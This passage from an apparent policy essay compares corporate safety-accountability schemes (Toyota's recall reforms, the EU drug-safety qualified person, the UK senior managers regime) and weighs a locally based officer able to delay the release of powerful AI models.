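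Not all of Toyota's American staff wanted recalls. The company's Washington office considered a limited recall of floor mats in 2007 a success because it saved more than $100 million, according to the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel's *A Road Forward* (2011). Giving a local office more power helps safety only if the right people in that office receive it.

The panel also found that Toyota shared warnings poorly between regions. Toyota had recalled a Lexus model in Britain in 2000 because its carpet mat could interfere with the accelerator, but American staff apparently never learned the details. In another case, Japanese drivers complained that an engine was "knocking" and American drivers that it was "hesitating". Toyota took almost two years to give American cars the software fix it had already made in Japan, partly because nobody quickly recognised that the two complaints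 described the same fault.

### How American regulators reached Japan

NHTSA could order a recall, but only after a formal investigation and a public hearing. Even then, the company could refuse until the agency proved in court that a defect created an unreasonable risk. As in the Challenger teleconference, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to stop. US Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told Congress that recalls happen fastest when the company announces them itself (*Toyota Gas Pedals*, 2010).

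Officials therefore pressured the people in Japan. At the hearing, LaHood agreed that Toyota had been slow to respond and said "that's the reason we went to Japan" and the reason he had talked directly to Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda (CNNMoney, 2010). In *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda* (2010), Toyoda promised Congress a system in which each region could make recall decisions "as necessary". LaHood went to Japan in May with the head of NHTSA, who told Congress that Toyota's changes were meant to give its American officials a direct role in recalls (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Update on Toyota and NHTSA'S Response*, 2010).

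The regulator's fines were small compared with Toyota's revenue. In April 2010, Toyota agreed to pay $16.375 million, the legal maximum, for reporting the sticky pedals late. Its worldwide revenue that year was about $184 billion, so it took in that much every 47 minutes. Two more penalties brought the year's total to $48.8 million.

In 2014, Toyota admitted misleading American customers and paid $1.2 billion to have a fraud charge deferred (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*). The company also had to accept an independent monitor, whose work included checking whether news of American accidents reached its engineers.

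Even this monitor lacked full access to headquarters. The agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), limited the monitor's responsibilities to Toyota's activities in the United States. The company promised only its "best efforts", consistent with Japanese law, to provide documents held in Japan. A British or European auditor examining a release decision made in San Francisco could face the same limit, and would then see the warning sent by the London office but not the discussion that followed in San Francisco.

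### More authority for the region

An advisory panel that Toyota appointed concluded that the company had given its North American operations "inadequate decision-making authority" over safety problems in their own market, according to CNNMoney's *Panel* (2011). Rodney Slater, a former US transportation secretary, chaired the panel.

Toyota's American divisions each reported separately to Japan, so the panel suggested that the company consider having a single chief executive for North America. It supported Toyota's decision to include senior North American executives in recall decisions for their region, but warned that committees can be too slow in an emergency. It also recommended that each local market have a chief safety officer who would handle defect investigations and recalls and report to a company-wide safety executive. Toyota had announced regional committees, but the panel noted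 that these seemed to be only advisory and that every member of the company's new board was an executive from Japan.

These changes did not end the problem. In 2012, Toyota agreed to pay another penalty, of $17.35 million, over its late recall of floor mats in about 154,000 Lexus vehicles, and to make further changes to how it reviewed safety in the United States (*Toyota Motor Corp. Will Pay Record $17.35 Million in Civil Penalties*). The case shows that local executives with a say in recalls can still act too slowly, but it doesn't show that the reforms failed, because outsiders can't count the recalls that regional staff sped up.

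An AI company could copy the panel's proposal by appointing a safety officer in London with a formal role in release decisions. But a carmaker can decide region by region more easily than an AI company can. Toyota could recall a car in America and keep selling the same car in Japan, whereas attackers can exploit a flaw in a model anywhere the model is available.

### The EU's qualified person for drug safety

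European law requires drug companies to have something like a local safety officer. Any company licensed to sell medicines in the EU must have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" (monitoring a medicine's safety once patients are using it). This person must live and work in the EU or a few closely associated countries, even if the company is headquartered elsewhere.

The qualified person sets up and maintains the company's safety monitoring system, keeps an overview of the risks of its products, and must be available to regulators at all hours. EU rules adopted in 2012 require the company to give this person enough authority to influence the system. Under official guidance, the person should also be able to contribute to risk management plans and to how the company responds to new dangers, for example through an urgent restriction on a medicine's use. This position is much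 stronger than that of an authorised representative under the AI Act, who mainly keeps documents and answers questions.

The qualified person has no legal veto over a launch. Regulators decide whether a medicine can go on sale and can later suspend it, so executives have a good reason to listen to the employee who deals with those regulators. The EU can also fine a company up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover for breaking safety monitoring rules on centrally licensed medicines. Whether a country can also punish the qualified person depends on its law.

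When Britain left the EU, the residence rule required companies whose qualified person lived in Britain to move that person or appoint someone else. But living in the right place doesn't guarantee that the qualified person knows what happens elsewhere. In 2012, British inspectors found that Roche, a Swiss drug company, had collected about 80,000 reports through an American programme for patients without checking whether they described side effects. More than 15,000 of the reports concerned deaths, many of which may have had nothing to do with the medicines.

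The European Medicines Agency later concluded that the missed reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for Roche's medicines. Roche had a qualified person throughout, yet the system this person was responsible for missed tens of thousands of reports from another continent. But inspectors could measure the company against a legal duty and question a named person, which helped them find the gap and get Roche to correct it.

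The role can also become a formality. One person may serve several companies, and small firms often hire an outside contractor. This can work well for a company with two old, familiar medicines, but a contractor who visits once a month is unlikely to overrule anyone. Because the EU requires every company to have a qualified person, there is no comparison group for measuring how many injuries the rule has prevented.

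### The UK's senior managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to show which individuals were responsible for banks' failures, because committees had made many of the decisions. The senior managers regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry, requires a regulator to approve the people in the most important jobs, and each of them has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for.

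If a firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can punish the senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally passed a tougher version that required managers to prove they had acted reasonably. Ministers dropped that requirement before it took effect, so regulators must prove that a manager failed to act reasonably.

The regime can apply to executives who live outside Britain. An executive of a foreign parent company needs approval as a "group entity senior manager" if they have significant influence over how a British bank or insurer runs its regulated business. Regulators can impose unlimited fines on senior managers, restrict their work or ban them from the industry. Making a reckless decision that causes a British bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

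However, a foreign executive who only sets strategy for the whole group, and leaves British managers to decide how to apply it, generally doesn't need approval. A parent company can therefore keep its executives outside the regime by giving responsibility to people in London. This is useful if those people can really refuse the parent's instructions, but otherwise they take the blame for decisions made elsewhere.

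A computer failure at TSB, a British bank then owned by Spain's Banco Sabadell, illustrates the danger. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system that another Sabadell company built and ran. Many customers couldn't use their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. In 2023, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the Sabadell company was ready. British regulators announced no penalty for any executive at Sabadell itself.

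Abarca's case resembles an AI release more closely than most banking scandals do, because it concerned a decision to launch a complex system on a particular date. The regulator criticised him for relying too much on the supplier's assurances. A senior manager who expects that kind of scrutiny has a strong personal reason to read the evaluator's report and record what they did about it.

In the regime's best-known penalty, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The case showed that regulators would punish a chief executive, but it didn't test the regime's reach abroad because Barclays is a British bank.

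Fines under the regime have been rare. Supporters can argue that this is because managers now behave better, and critics can argue that it is because regulators find cases too hard to prove. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which enforces the regime with one other regulator, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working. There is stronger evidence that executives keep better records than that they make safer decisions.

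### What would make either remedy work for AI?

A local safety officer would need to see the test results before a launch, while executives could still change the plan. The drug safety role is a poor model for this because it mostly concerns products already on sale. An AI officer with only those duties could help restrict a model after an attack on a hospital, but might learn of the flaw too late to prevent the attack.

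The officer would also need reliable access to the model, which an American export order like the one in June 2026 could remove overnight. A law could require the company to delay its local launch until the officer regained access.

The hardest problem is that models are released worldwide. A British law that let the officer block only the British launch would not stop attackers elsewhere from using the model. If the law let the officer block the launch everywhere, the US government would probably object to Britain controlling what Americans could use, and the company might prefer to leave Britain.

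A more modest power would avoid much of this conflict. The law could require the officer to write an opinion on each major release, and the company to send it to the board and the regulator before launching in Britain. Executives could still launch in America, but they would know that a regulator had a dated warning. This would also prevent a repeat of the Challenger teleconference, in which managers replaced the engineers' recommendation before it reached the people with the final say.

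Such an opinion would matter only if the regulator could act on it. The EU's AI Office can keep a model off the market, so the EU could add this role to its existing law fairly easily. Britain would first need to give a regulator that power. But most of the labs' overseas safety researchers work in Britain, so an officer living in the EU could be far from both the evaluators and the executives.

The officer would need protection from dismissal and enough seniority to attend the meetings where executives decide on a launch. Without these, a company could appoint someone agreeable. This has already happened in India, which since 2021 has required large social media companies to appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in the country and can be prosecuted if the company breaks the rules. Twitter first gave the job to a temporary contract worker, and appointed a permanent employee only after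 a Delhi court objected.

A government can also abuse this kind of law. Critics called India's rule hostage-taking because officials who wanted a post removed could threaten an employee in India. A law on AI officers would therefore need to limit their duties to severe safety risks, and punish them for concealing evidence or neglecting their work rather than for the output of their company's model.

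Britain would need new legislation to hold AI executives abroad personally responsible. British regulators can require a foreign banker to seek approval because nobody can run a bank in Britain without a licence. AI companies need no such licence to offer a model there, so the regulator would have nothing to withhold. Parliament would have to create a licence for AI companies, or make it illegal to supply the most powerful models without naming the executive who approves their release.

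The law would also have to prevent the company from naming someone who can't stop the release, such as its British sales manager. It could define the responsible person as whoever can stop the release, wherever they live. At Anthropic, that would mean the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The penalties would need to matter to such people. A fine the size of Staley's would mean little to the founder of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, though a public finding that they had ignored a specific warning might matter more. Collecting a fine from someone in California could also be difficult.

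### Has anyone proposed it?

In 2023 and again in 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill that would require businesses that develop or use AI to have an AI officer responsible for its safe and fair use. The bill did not require the officer to live in Britain, nor did it give them power over a release. It was a private member's bill without government support, so it had little chance of becoming law.

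California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to the senior managers regime. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by their chief technology officer or someone more senior. A named executive would have had to vouch for the company's compliance, but the law would have applied in the state where most of the executives already worked.

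Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's requests for information. That manager can go to prison for up to two years if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent certain offences, such as giving Ofcom false information. Parliament could extend this requirement to AI developers without inventing a new kind of law. The change would help officials find out what a company knew about a model, but would not by itself let anyone delay a launch.

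No prominent proposal appears to call for an officer who must live in the host country and has authority over a model's worldwide release. A company could create the job without waiting for a law. It could let a senior safety officer in London postpone any launch for three days, and allow only the chief executive to overrule the officer, in writing and with a copy to the board. In the hospital example, three days would be enough for the San Francisco office to repeat the evaluator's test and for her to attack the new classifier.
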